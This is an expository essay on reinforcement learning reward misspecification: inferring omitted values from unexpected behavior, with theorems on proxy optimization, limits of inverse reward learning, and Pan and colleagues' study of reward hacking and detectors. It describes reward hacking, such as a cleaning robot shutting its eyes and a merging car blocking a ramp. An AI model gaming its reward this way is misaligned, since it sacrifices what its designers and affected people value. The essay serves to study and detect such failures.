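# Inferring what a reward function left out from the unexpected behavior of the system trained on it

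## The problem: from an unexpected action to a missing value

In reinforcement learning, designers write a reward function, a rule that gives a system's behavior a numerical score, and a training procedure adjusts the system to maximize its total score. Sometimes the trained system earns a high score by doing something its designers reject. A likely explanation is that the reward function left out something they cared about. The designers then use the reward function and the observed behavior to infer which of their values is missing.

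### Training on a reward

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes training as a loop. At each step, the system receives a description of its situation (the state) and picks an action. The environment then returns a number (the reward) and a new state. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. Training looks for the policy with the highest total reward over a whole run, so a well-trained system will accept a loss now for a larger gain later. Bista's example is a drone that serves phone users from the air and leaves a crowd of them so it can recharge. Nobody tells the system which action was correct. It gets only the reward, and training does not favor anything the reward leaves out.

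Much of the research on faulty rewards writes the reward as a weighted sum. A feature is a measurable aspect of a situation or course of action, such as the number of gravel cells on a route, and each feature gets a weight. If φ(ξ) lists the features of a route ξ, and w lists the weights, then

R(ξ) = w · φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₖφₖ(ξ).

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) used this form, and robotics researchers still do. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), for example, writes w* for a person's true weights, which the robot does not know. A feature omitted from the formula has a weight of zero, so a system that maximizes the sum will trade away any amount of that feature for the smallest increase in the sum.

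The proxy reward is the one the system trains on, which the designers wrote or had a computer learn. The intended reward, often called the true reward in papers, is what the designers want, whether or not they could write it down. An omitted value is something the designers care about that the proxy reward leaves out.

For language models, the proxy is often learned. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns from their choices to give any answer a single score. Other training runs score answers with automatic checks, such as unit tests for code. Both methods combine many considerations into one number. A learned score also has no short list of weights to read, so an engineer may have to work out what the proxy rewards before asking what it omits.

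### A delivery robot and a flower bed

A minimal constructed example shows the problem. Engineers build a delivery robot and write a reward that subtracts 1 for each paved cell the robot crosses and 3 for each gravel cell. The site where they design the reward has no flower beds. The robot then moves to a new site, where it can reach an address by two routes.

| | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
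| Paved cells | 2 | 4 |
| Gravel cells | 0 | 0 |
| Flower-bed cells | 1 | 0 |
| Passes under an occupied window | yes | no |
| Cost under the written reward | 2 | 4 |

The reward has no term for the flower-bed cell, so the robot gets no penalty for crossing it and takes the shortcut. The site's owner, whose wishes the engineers meant to serve, objects.

The example is a domestic version of one by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which an engineer writes a reward for a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where possible. The engineer considers only grass and dirt. The robot later encounters lava, for which the reward has no sensible value, and drives into it. The original terrain had no lava, so the robot would have driven the same way there whether or not the reward heavily penalized lava, and no amount of testing there could have revealed the omission. Likewise, testing on a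 site without flower beds cannot reveal that the reward leaves them out.

### What the objection adds

It is natural to think that the robot has revealed something by driving over the flowers. About the owner's values, it has revealed nothing. The engineers already had the reward and could have had the map, and from those two they could have worked out the route before the robot moved, since 2 is less than 4. The robot would have taken the same route for an owner who loved the flower bed, an owner who planned to dig it up, and an owner who worried only about the person behind the window. An observation that comes out the same under every hypothesis cannot help anyone choose among them. (Matters are different when the reward itself is unknown. Then the route is evidence about the reward, though still not about what the owner wanted.)

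The new information comes from the complaint. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, explain why a complaint can be so informative. They treat a person's reaction to a robot as a choice among options, often unstated, and assume that the person tends to choose what the intended reward ranks higher. For example, pushing a robot onto another path is a choice between two paths, and switching it off is a choice between letting it continue and having it stand still from then on.

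Suppose the owner means that the robot should have taken the detour. Let f be the charge the owner would put on crossing a flower-bed cell and n the charge for passing under an occupied window, and suppose that the owner accepts the charge of 1 per paved cell. In the owner's terms the shortcut costs 2 + f + n and the detour costs 4. Preferring the detour means that

2 + f + n > 4, and so f + n > 2.

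The complaint rules out the possibility that f and n are both zero. But the inequality constrains only their sum, so it allows a penalty of 3 for flowers and none for noise, the reverse, or 1.5 for each. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, identify this as a general weakness of correcting robots by moving them, since one correction changes many features together. The complaint also gives no information about gravel, because neither route crosses any. Jeon and colleagues make the same point with a robot that can go over or around a rug. A person's preference for the path around it is evidence about the rug but not about the destination, which both paths reach.

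The calculation depends on a guess about which options the owner was comparing. If the owner had hit the off switch, the alternative would have been a stationary robot and an undelivered parcel, and the complaint would have implied a much larger objection to the shortcut. Jeon and colleagues warn that unstated options are risky because nobody observes them, and an engineer who guesses them wrongly may infer the wrong reward. People also make mistakes, so Jeon and colleagues assume that a person is more likely to choose a better option, but not certain to.

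A worse difficulty is that the list of features may be wrong. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) notes that corrections become hard to interpret when the robot's hypothesis space, the set of candidate rewards it can consider, does not adequately represent what the person prefers. Perhaps the owner objected because the robot had strayed onto a neighbor's land, not because of the flowers or the noise. Many values of f and n would still fit the complaint, but none would capture the reason for it.

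### The order of the diagnosis

Getting from the shortcut to a missing value takes five steps.

1. Someone records the behavior: the robot crossed a flower bed and passed under a window.
2. Someone objects to it and, with luck, says what the robot should have done.
3. The engineers list the causes that could have produced the behavior, a faulty reward among them, and rule out what they can.
4. If the reward is at fault, they list the values it may have omitted. Here those are the flowers and the quiet of the person indoors.
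5. They test the candidates against cases in which the candidates lead to different predictions.

The objection is a separate step because surprising behavior is often fine. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of unexpected behavior by AI systems, and some of them are successes. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that was so strange that expert spectators wondered whether the human operator had misplaced the stone. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and strong players have since adopted the idea. Nobody looked for a value missing from AlphaGo's reward, because the move didn't reveal one.

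Before inferring a missing value from an unexpected action, we need to establish the action's cause, because a bad reward and bad training can produce the same behavior. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, shows this on a grid of 25 cells with a distant goal worth 10 and some nearer pits that normally carry a penalty of 10. When Jueng changed the pits to give a reward of 5, the trained agent ended in a pit in all ten runs, even though the goal was still the better destination under that reward. After the usual discount for delay, the goal was worth 6.38 from the start, against about 4.0 for a pit. The agent had kept falling into the pits during training, which ended each attempt before it could learn about the goal. When Jueng raised the pit reward to 20, the agent again chose a pit in all ten runs, but now a pit was the best choice under the reward. A pit becomes the better choice when its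 reward exceeds about 7.77. Jueng admits to having first misread the result at the lower setting as a reward problem. For the delivery robot, the equivalent check takes one line of arithmetic and shows that the shortcut is the highest-scoring route under the reward as written.

That check does not detect other causes. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a supervisor who wants a machine to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches, but who confuses the switches. Any reward that looks right to the supervisor will send the machine to the unsafe state, so any reward that works will look wrong. The problem is the supervisor's false belief about the world, not a value missing from the reward, and adding terms will not help until someone corrects that belief. The paper concludes that it can be a mistake to look for a single true reward, and proposes working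 with people's expectations about outcomes instead. That warning is fair for cases like the switches, but it has less force for the flower bed, where the owner understands what the robot did and dislikes it.

The reward may also have been adequate in training while the system learned to pursue something else that correlated with it, a failure known as goal misgeneralization. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) recounts an earlier semi-formal definition, in which the system behaves as though directed at a goal but earns little of the intended reward. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralization among terms synonymous with or close to reward hacking. That grouping is unhelpful for diagnosis because the two failures need different repairs.

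A good test separates the candidate explanations. Adding a penalty of 3 for flower-bed cells does not, because the shortcut's penalty would then be 5 and the robot would leave it even if noise were the only problem. In that case, it would still drive under other windows wherever the ground was paved. Ngui and colleagues propose holding the robot's motion fixed and letting the person change the surroundings as one way to separate them. If the owner is content with the same route once the flower bed has moved, the window was not the problem.

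### Reward hacking and side effects

Reward hacking means obtaining high proxy reward by means that the designers would reject. A harmful side effect is damage to something the reward ignores, caused while the system successfully completes its task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates both with a cleaning robot. If the robot knocks over a vase to clean faster, the broken vase is a side effect. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can hack the reward by shutting its eyes and leaving the office dirty.

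The delivery robot's shortcut is a side effect in this sense, because the parcel arrives. A side effect suggests that an engineer should look for a term missing from the reward. The reward for the robot with its eyes shut already includes a term for mess, so the engineer should look at how that term measures it.

The boundary is not firm, and the best-known formal definition does not use it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and an intended reward hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. The shortcut and the detour are such a pair, even though the flower bed resembles the vase. The definition also shows that an omission can be harmless. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the written reward counts the attic and the bedroom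 but leaves out the kitchen, a choice that scores higher under it is never worse for the owner, because the kitchen alone is never worth more than a room that the reward counts. If the reward counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, while the owner would prefer the two rooms. So even when a reward lacks a term for something, that omission may not have caused the trouble.

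### Three kinds of evidence

Three bodies of work bear on this problem, and they start from different evidence. The oldest comes from statistics, where a model that predicts an outcome from several variables may leave out one that matters. Statisticians' evidence is the measured outcome in each case and any pattern in the model's errors. An engineer working with a reward function has no such measurements of what people wanted unless somebody supplies them.

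Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as an observation about the intended one and interprets it in light of the environment the designer wrote it for. They assume that designers tend to pick rewards that produce good behavior in the settings they had in mind. If the designer's test site was full of flower beds, leaving them out of the reward is therefore good evidence that the designer was indifferent to them, but if the site had none, the omission means little.

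Investigators of real incidents work from training records, especially a second measure of success that the system was not trained on. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) says they look for a proxy score that rises from one stage of training to the next while separately judged performance falls. It adds that some cases never show this sign, because an exploit can be present from the beginning or can raise the score without changing the quality of the work. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a clear instance of the sign in an agent rewarded with a weighted sum of five components, one for correct answers and four for good working habits such as avoiding redundant steps. Around step 1,302, the scores for habits were still climbing but accuracy had begun to fall. The reward curve alone suggested that the run was going well, and the trainers could see the problem only because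 they were plotting accuracy separately.

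## What behavior can and cannot reveal in principle

An optimizer will sacrifice whatever its reward omits for more reward, so an omitted value tends to show up as unexpected behavior. An investigator can look for such behavior without knowing in advance which value is missing. Inferring the reward from the behavior is harder, because many different rewards produce the same behavior.

### Why an omission leaves a trace

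*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a person who values L features of the world, called attributes, and a robot whose reward includes only J of them, where J < L. A state of the world is a list of numbers s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute. The person's utility U(s) serves as the intended reward and rises with every attribute. The robot's proxy reward rises with every attribute it includes and does not depend on the others.

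No attribute i can fall below its floor, bᵢ. A resource constraint, c(s) ≤ 0, also limits the robot. Because c rises with every attribute, increasing one leaves less room for the others. The robot changes the world gradually and, by assumption, eventually pushes the proxy as high as the constraint allows.

By Theorem 1 of the paper, if the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor in that state. To see why, suppose some unmentioned attribute k ended above its floor. The robot could then lower k a little and use the freed resource to raise a mentioned attribute j. The constraint would still hold, and the proxy would be higher, because it counts j and ignores k. So the supposed final state was not the best one under the proxy, which contradicts the assumption that the robot reaches the best one.

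That proof doesn't use the person's utility. It relies only on the facts that maintaining k uses a shared resource and that the proxy ignores k, so it applies equally to something that nobody values.

### A worked example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes: ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). Utility is A + B + C + D. User attention and screen space are limited, which the example represents by requiring A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. A sum of squares rises with an attribute only while that attribute is not negative, so the example fits the model's assumptions if every attribute's floor is zero.

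Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use A + B as the proxy. Putting any of the resource into C or D doesn't increase the proxy, so the system sets both to zero. A + B is then largest when A and B are both √50, or about 7.07, which gives a utility of 14.1. If the system had split the resource evenly among all four attributes, each would have been 5 and utility would have been 20.

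The path to that end point is also informative. In the paper, the site starts with a chronological or random feed and plenty of diversity and well-being. Suppose A and B start at 2 each, C and D share the rest of the resource equally, and the system raises A and B together.

| A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Proxy reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.78 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 2.78 | 13 | 18.6 |
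| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises in every row of the table, while utility rises and then falls. Much of the fall comes at the very end, where the last step adds about 0.14 to the proxy and takes a full point from each of C and D. Including more attributes in the proxy reduces the loss. A proxy with one attribute ends at a utility of 10, and a proxy with three ends at 17.3.

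### When the loss is serious

In this example utility cannot fall very far, because nothing can go below zero. Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which the loss has no such limit. The first is that, for any level of utility u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Loosely, if the robot changes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than u. The second is that at least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough minimum. When both hold, optimizing the proxy eventually takes utility below u, regardless of which attributes the designers mentioned or how the robot optimizes.

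The following example fails the first condition and shows why it is needed. Suppose there are two attributes, x and y, with x + y ≤ 10, and utility is x + y. By Theorem 1, a robot rewarded only for x will drive y to its minimum. If that minimum is −1,000, x ends at 1,010. Utility is still 10, so the person has lost nothing, because the two attributes trade one for one at every level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the outcome in Theorem 1 may be optimal.

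Harm comes from exchange rates that worsen as the robot goes on. The paper measures this with what it calls the sensitivity of an attribute, the utility gained by raising it per unit of resource:

sensitivity of i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂c/∂sᵢ).

For the recommendation system, this is 1/(2sᵢ). In the fourth row of the table, a unit of resource adds either 1/14 of a point of revenue or half a point of diversity, so the system is giving up diversity for revenue worth a seventh as much.

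### Looking for what the system ran down

The theorem suggests that an investigator can look for omissions from the reward among the things that declined during optimization. The investigator compares the world before and after optimization, lists whatever decreased, removes anything the reward already covers, and asks whether anyone wanted the rest. The list would include diversity and well-being for the recommendation system, and the flower bed for the delivery robot.

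The rule has a practical weakness. The designers left out well-being because it was so hard to measure, so they probably have no record of its decline. Investigators may have to start measuring things for which there is no baseline.

An omitted value may also leave no trace in behavior. If preserving it doesn't reduce the reward, optimization doesn't favor sacrificing it. The delivery robot crossed the flower bed because the detour would have earned 2 less reward. If both routes had crossed the same number of paved cells, they would have earned the same reward, and the robot might have gone around the flowers for years. The omission would have become visible only at a site with a longer detour.

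A value can also survive because it moves together with something the reward does mention. The proof of Theorem 1 assumes that the robot can lower k without lowering j. If people on some site engage well only when the content is varied, a system that cut diversity would lose engagement quality too, and so the proxy protects diversity without mentioning it. That protection lasts exactly as long as the link does. (In regression, by contrast, a link between an omitted variable and an included one is what produces omitted-variable bias.)

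Weak optimization also hides omissions, so good results from a weak system are poor evidence that its reward is complete. An investigator who examined the recommendation system at the second row of the table would find that utility had risen from 17.6 to 20 and might well approve the reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that for any amount of information about the intended reward, however small, some proxy carrying that amount improves on the present state of affairs if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. It also proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing expected proxy reward will cause a catastrophe unless the designers supplied an astronomical amount of information.

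The opposite mistake is to read too much into a trace. The proof of Theorem 1 never uses the person's utility, so an optimizer also reduces things that nobody cares about. The recommendation system might drop stale announcements and duplicate posts along with the diverse content, and users might be glad it did. An investigator with only the before-and-after comparison can list what was lost but can't tell which losses matter to anyone.

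Finding no omitted attributes does not show that a reward function is sound. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report Neth's criticism that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that leave some attributes out entirely, whereas a proxy might instead respond to every attribute but in too simple a way. The paper also identifies a condition under which a proxy that depends on every attribute can still be catastrophic, meaning that optimizing it without limit reduces human value to its minimum.

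The simplest example from Cross and colleagues has no attributes. Two trains approach a junction with two switches, which gives four possible settings. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, at 0. The agent's value function agrees on the first three but gives the crash 1.0, so the agent crashes the trains. Searching for a missing term wouldn't reveal the problem, because the function does score the crash but scores it wrongly. Cross and colleagues prove that, in any finite world where people value some states more than others but regard none as perfect, a check that allows even one state to be misvalued will let some catastrophic function through. The proof doesn't estimate how often training would produce such a function.

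### Updating the proxy as the world changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who checks the state of the world at regular intervals and either issues a new proxy or switches the robot off. Without further assumptions this does not help, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of an attribute the proxy omits, for a tiny gain in one it includes, before the person has time to react. The only safe choice is then to switch the robot off at once.

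An efficient robot lowers an attribute left out of the proxy only to put the freed resource into attributes the proxy includes. For such a robot, the person should include the J attributes with the highest sensitivity in the current state. By Theorem 3, any small enough efficient change that raises this proxy also raises utility. The person can repeat this step until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, as long as the robot changes the world slowly compared with the time between reviews.

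At the start of the recommendation example, A and B each have a sensitivity of 1/4 and C and D each have about 1/14, so the theorem recommends rewarding A + B. Once all four attributes reach 5, each has a sensitivity of 1/10, the guarantee no longer holds, and the person should stop the system. A + B was a good reward in the first row of the table and a bad one in the fourth, although it omitted the same two values throughout. An investigator who asks only what a reward omits may miss when the omission began to matter, which is more useful to know.

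Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a stronger result by adding a second assumption, that the robot can hold every unmentioned attribute constant. If the person then mentions the most and least sensitive attributes at each review, the world converges on the best feasible state. They admit that both assumptions would be hard to satisfy in practice. A robot can hardly avoid affecting many attributes that nobody has listed for it.

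The result is also hard to use for diagnosis, because the person needs the full list of attributes and their current sensitivities to choose each new proxy. That information is most of what a diagnosis is meant to find. The result supports frequent review by someone who will recognize a loss when they see it, but it offers no method for finding a value that the person has forgotten.

### One behavior, many rewards

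So far, the investigator has been able to read the reward function. Sometimes nobody has a readable version, and when the agent is a person, no written reward exists. Inverse reinforcement learning studies how to infer a reward from behavior. Its basic obstacle is partial identifiability, which means that even unlimited evidence of a given kind can fit more than one reward function.

Suppose someone finds the delivery robot without documentation and sees it take the shortcut, which crosses two paved cells and one flower-bed cell, instead of a detour of four paved cells. Let p be the penalty per paved cell and f the penalty per flower-bed cell. The choice implies 2p + f < 4p, so f must be less than 2p. If p is 1, f could be 0, 1.5, or −5, which would reward the robot for trampling flowers. Watching more routes would narrow the range of f relative to p. But no route could distinguish penalties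 of 1 and 0 from penalties of 10 and 0, because multiplying every penalty by ten changes no choice.

Reward functions can also differ in ways that are harder to spot. A commuter can walk straight home or stop at a café on the way, and discounts a reward that comes one step later by a factor of 0.9. Under one reward function, going straight home is worth 1 and the café is worth 0. Under another, going straight home is still worth 1, but entering the café gives a reward of 900 and leaving it gives −1,000. The café route is still worth 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so the commuter goes straight home under both.

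Potential shaping turns the first reward into the second. It assigns a number Φ to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. In the example, Φ is 1,000 at the café and zero elsewhere. The additions cancel along every route, so they don't affect which route is best. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for a standard model of noisy choice, that behavior identifies a reward except for potential shaping and changes to the reward in situations the agent never reaches. The second exception applies to the delivery robot, whose original site had no flower beds.

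A reward can even fit any such behavior perfectly by restating it, which explains nothing. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities is always a solution. If the commuter goes straight home on 80% of evenings, that choice gets a reward of log 0.8, or −0.22, and the café gets log 0.2, or −1.61. The model takes each choice with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, which returns 80% and 20%. Future choices do not change this, because the probabilities at any later point sum to 1 and log 1 is zero, so the future adds nothing to the value of either option.

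Economists met this problem separately when they tried to infer preferences from sequences of choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that their model is the same as the noisy-choice model in machine learning. It also describes their classical remedy, which is to assume that the reward for one "anchor" action in each state is known. This works because the assumption adds information that the behavior does not contain.

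### How much the ambiguity matters

Inferring a reward from behavior requires a behavioral model, which is an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly how ambiguous the reward remains under the three most common models. The optimality model assumes the agent always takes a best action. The Boltzmann-rational model assumes the agent is more likely to take better actions, and a "temperature" parameter sets how strongly it favors them. The maximal causal entropy model assumes the agent values some randomness in its choices alongside its reward.

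Under the two noisy models, the ambiguity is harmless as long as the investigator uses the inferred reward in the environment where the agent acted, because all the candidate reward functions that fit the behavior rank policies in the same order there. Under the optimality model, the candidates share the same best policies but may rank the rest differently.

A perfect agent reveals less about its reward than one that makes mistakes, because how often an agent makes mistakes depends on how much is at stake. For example, suppose a Boltzmann-rational robot with a temperature parameter of 1 receives a penalty of 1 for each paved cell it crosses. If there is no penalty for crossing flowers, the total penalty is 2 for the shortcut and 4 for the detour, and the robot takes the shortcut 88% of the time. If crossing a flower bed adds a penalty of 1, the shortcut's total rises to 3, and the robot takes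 it only 73% of the time. A perfect optimizer takes the shortcut every time in both cases, so an observer could not tell the two rewards apart.

Conclusions about a reward drawn from behavior in one environment do not safely carry over to another. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the discount factor or in how the environment responds to actions, two rewards that fit the old behavior equally well can rank policies in opposite orders. Investigators would most like a guarantee in this case, because an omission often comes to light only when a system moves to a new environment.

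### When the behavioral model is slightly wrong

Those results assume that the investigator has the right behavioral model, and no simple model of people is right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked how wrong the model can be before the inferred reward is wrong too. They first tested whether the inferred and true rewards have the same best policies. By this test, the optimality model must be exactly right, but the Boltzmann-rational model still works for any agent that takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often.

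A stricter test requires the inferred reward and the true reward to rank all policies the same way. The only error the Boltzmann-rational model can have and still pass this test is a wrong temperature, which multiplies the inferred reward by a constant and so doesn't change the ranking. For the maximal causal entropy model, the only such error is a wrong weight on randomness. All three models fail both tests if they assume the wrong discount factor or are wrong about how the environment responds to actions.

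Both tests are all-or-nothing. In that paper, Skalse and Abate supposed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking, but left the question for later work. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that it need not. It measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so an inferred reward at that distance from the true one is little better than one chosen at random. The paper proves that no error in the discount factor is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5.

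The café shows how this can happen. Suppose one commuter has the plain reward and another has the reward with the payments of 900 and −1,000. Both discount by 0.9, and both walk straight home. An investigator wrongly believes that they discount by 0.89. Because the two commuters behave identically, any method must infer the same reward for both. But at a discount of 0.89, going home is still better under the plain reward, while under the other reward the café is worth 900 − 890 = 10, more than the 1 for going home. In a world with only this one decision, the two rewards are a distance of 1 apart, so a single answer must be at least 0.5 from one of them. A smaller error in the discount factor has the same effect if the payments are larger. For example, if the investigator assumes 0.899, payments of 9,000 and −10,000 also make the café worth 10.

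Mistakes about the environment have a similar effect. Skalse and Abate give the example of a grid with slippery ground, where an agent that steps right lands straight to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of those landings, and another gives −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for either diagonal, which also averages 1. For steps to the left, both rewards have the opposite signs. On slippery ground the two rewards are equivalent, and the agent heads right under both. But an investigator who thinks the ground is dry, so that every step lands where the agent aims it, will judge that the first reward favors going right and the second favors going left.

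Small errors in the observations can matter too. Suppose one person prefers the café to home by 0.01, and another prefers home by the same amount. In the Boltzmann-rational model with a temperature of 1, they choose the café on 50.25% and 49.75% of evenings, respectively. An error of half a percentage point in the recorded frequency therefore reverses the inferred preference, and the distance between the two rewards is 1, the maximum. That distance ignores how strong the preferences are, and the mistake does little harm to someone who is almost indifferent. Skalse and Abate concede that their basic proof shows the problem only for rewards very close to zero. Excluding small rewards does not solve it, however, because a reward can contain very large numbers that cancel out and leave only a faint preference, as in the café example.

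All these theorems concern the worst case, so a single pair of rewards is enough to defeat a guarantee, even if the inference would go well for nearly every other reward. Few people like entering a café exactly as much as they dislike leaving it, and an investigator who expects simple rewards would discard that candidate. Skalse and Abate similarly point out that if the true reward function rewards only one transition, a wrong discount factor stops mattering, because it no longer affects which policies are best. They also note that such a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it. Experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, which Skalse and Abate cite, offer some encouragement. A wrong behavioral model led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved. Inference from behavior is therefore not hopeless, but its accuracy depends on assumptions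 about which rewards are plausible, and an investigator has to defend those assumptions on other grounds.

It is hard to learn the behavioral model from the same data as the reward, because different combinations of the two can produce the same behavior. Someone who always takes the best route under one reward behaves exactly like someone who always takes the worst route under its negative. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that preferring the simplest joint explanation does not rule out such degenerate answers.

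### People and trained systems

Skalse and Abate were concerned mainly with inferring human preferences. Engineers studying a system they trained themselves are better placed, because they can look up the discount factor and may have the simulator's code and, often, the reward. They can also test the system in as many new environments as they like. Skalse and Abate credit Cao and colleagues with showing that behavior from several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

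Investigators can also compare a language model before and after training. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs a reward from the responses that training made more likely, but acknowledges that several rewards can produce the same policy. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) recommends describing the whole set of rewards that fit a model's behavior, because a single best guess hides how many others fit equally well.

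A trained system can still violate the investigator's assumptions about how it behaves, such as the assumption that it acts optimally. In Jueng's grid experiment, an investigator who saw only the final behavior and assumed optimality would have inferred that a pit's reward was at least 7.77 when it was 5, even with the right discount factor and map. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) adds another unknown, the system's own model of how the world works, which behavior also only partly identifies. The paper therefore examines the range of actions that remain possible in a new situation, without trying to settle on one explanation.

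Investigators who study a person's choices are trying to recover the reward that person cares about, but those who study a trained system can at best recover the reward that training favored. For example, a perfect reconstruction of a delivery robot's reward might show zero penalty for crossing both flower beds and manhole covers. To learn that the first zero is a mistake and the second is not, the engineers would have to study the owner, perhaps by noticing that the owner always walks around the flower bed and straight over the manhole covers. Because this is an inference about a person, the owner's unknown beliefs, habits and patience could all introduce errors.

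## Confirming a fault and ruling out other causes

An investigator often starts with odd behavior and has to find out whether it is a fault. If it is, a value missing from the reward is one of six possible causes.

### Odd behavior that was right

Move 37, which AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, shows that strange behavior is weak evidence of a fault. Go players learn from an early age to play a move called a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line of the board, and AlphaGo played one on the fifth. Dharna and colleagues collected the memories of two researchers at DeepMind, which built AlphaGo. David Silver, who was in Seoul for the match, recalls that the move broke every convention of the game. Marc Lanctot was watching in London, where the colleague narrating the match stopped talking for a moment. The people in that room then spent an hour or two unsure how the game would go. Although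 they had helped build the system, they could not tell whether the move was a blunder until they saw the result of the game.

Go is an easy case because the designers wanted wins and rewarded winning. A strange move could be a mistake or a discovery, but it was unlikely to reveal something the designers valued and had left out of the reward.

The poker program Libratus, which beat top professionals in 2017, is a similar case. It sometimes bet around $10,000 into a $100 pot. Strong players had long ignored such "overbets" because they associated them with bad players. Each evening, the researchers gave the professionals a log of every hand the program had held, but the professionals still lost. Overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

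Diplodocus, Meta's program for a version of the board game Diplomacy without negotiation, is harder to judge. It played Germany mainly as a naval power, which left the western border weak and depended on France not attacking. The expert player Markus Zijlstra suspects that he would do better on average if he copied this opening, but he avoids it because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in. Dharna and colleagues explain that training maximizes the average result, while people often give extra weight to the worst case. The opening was a success for a team that wanted the highest average, but if Zijlstra had commissioned a program to play for him, the same opening would have exposed a real omission, because he values consistency and the reward does not include it.

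### Comparing a system with a trusted one

One way to look for faults is to compare a new system with an older one that people have already checked. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tried this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, an early systematic study of reward hacking. They used four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxies of three kinds and paired each with a "true" reward, so they could train a system on the proxy and measure the true reward it earned.

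| Kind of error | What it means | Example from traffic | Proxies that lowered the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The right considerations have the wrong relative importance | Too small a penalty for acceleration | 1 of 4 |
| Ontological | A different measure stands in for the same concept | Average speed in place of commuting time | 3 of 4 |
| Scope | The measure covers too small an area or period | Speed measured only on highways | 1 of 1 |

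With so few proxies, all chosen by the researchers, the last column does not show which kind of error is the most dangerous.

Pan and colleagues' three kinds of fault do not include omission. The purest case of omission in their study is a COVID proxy reward that covers health and the economy but leaves out political cost. They classed this proxy as ontological. Larger models trained on it imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low, but people had to accept strict rules when they could see little sign of illness.

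The insulin example depends even more on whose wishes count. The proxy measured the risk to the patient's health, and the true reward measured the expected cost of treatment. Larger models lowered the risk but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved. A patient with little money might object to the extra cost, while a richer one might be grateful for the lower risk.

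Four of the nine proxies produced a sudden change in behavior as the models grew. In one traffic simulation, the proxy was the average speed of all cars, and the system controlled a car joining a highway. Small models merged, slowing the other cars slightly. Larger models stopped on the ramp, which raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway didn't have to slow down, but the passengers in the stopped car made no progress. Testing a small model would not have revealed the problem. Checking that the proxy and the true reward usually rise together would not have revealed it either, because hacking also occurred where the two were strongly correlated.

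Pan and colleagues then tested whether detectors could find the bad policies without access to the true reward. They gave each detector a trusted policy, a small or medium-sized model with acceptable behavior. As the policy being tested ran, the detector repeatedly compared the actions the two policies were likely to take in the same situation and combined the differences into one score. The researchers graded each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen bad policy a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, which is 50% for random guessing.

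All three detectors fell below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. One, which averaged the differences, reached 88.9% on one traffic task but 45.2% on the COVID task. Another, which used the range of the differences, reached 88.1% on the COVID task but 57.1% on a different traffic task. These figures are rough because each task included only 10 to 23 policies, but an investigator who did not already know the fault would have had no way to pick the right detector.

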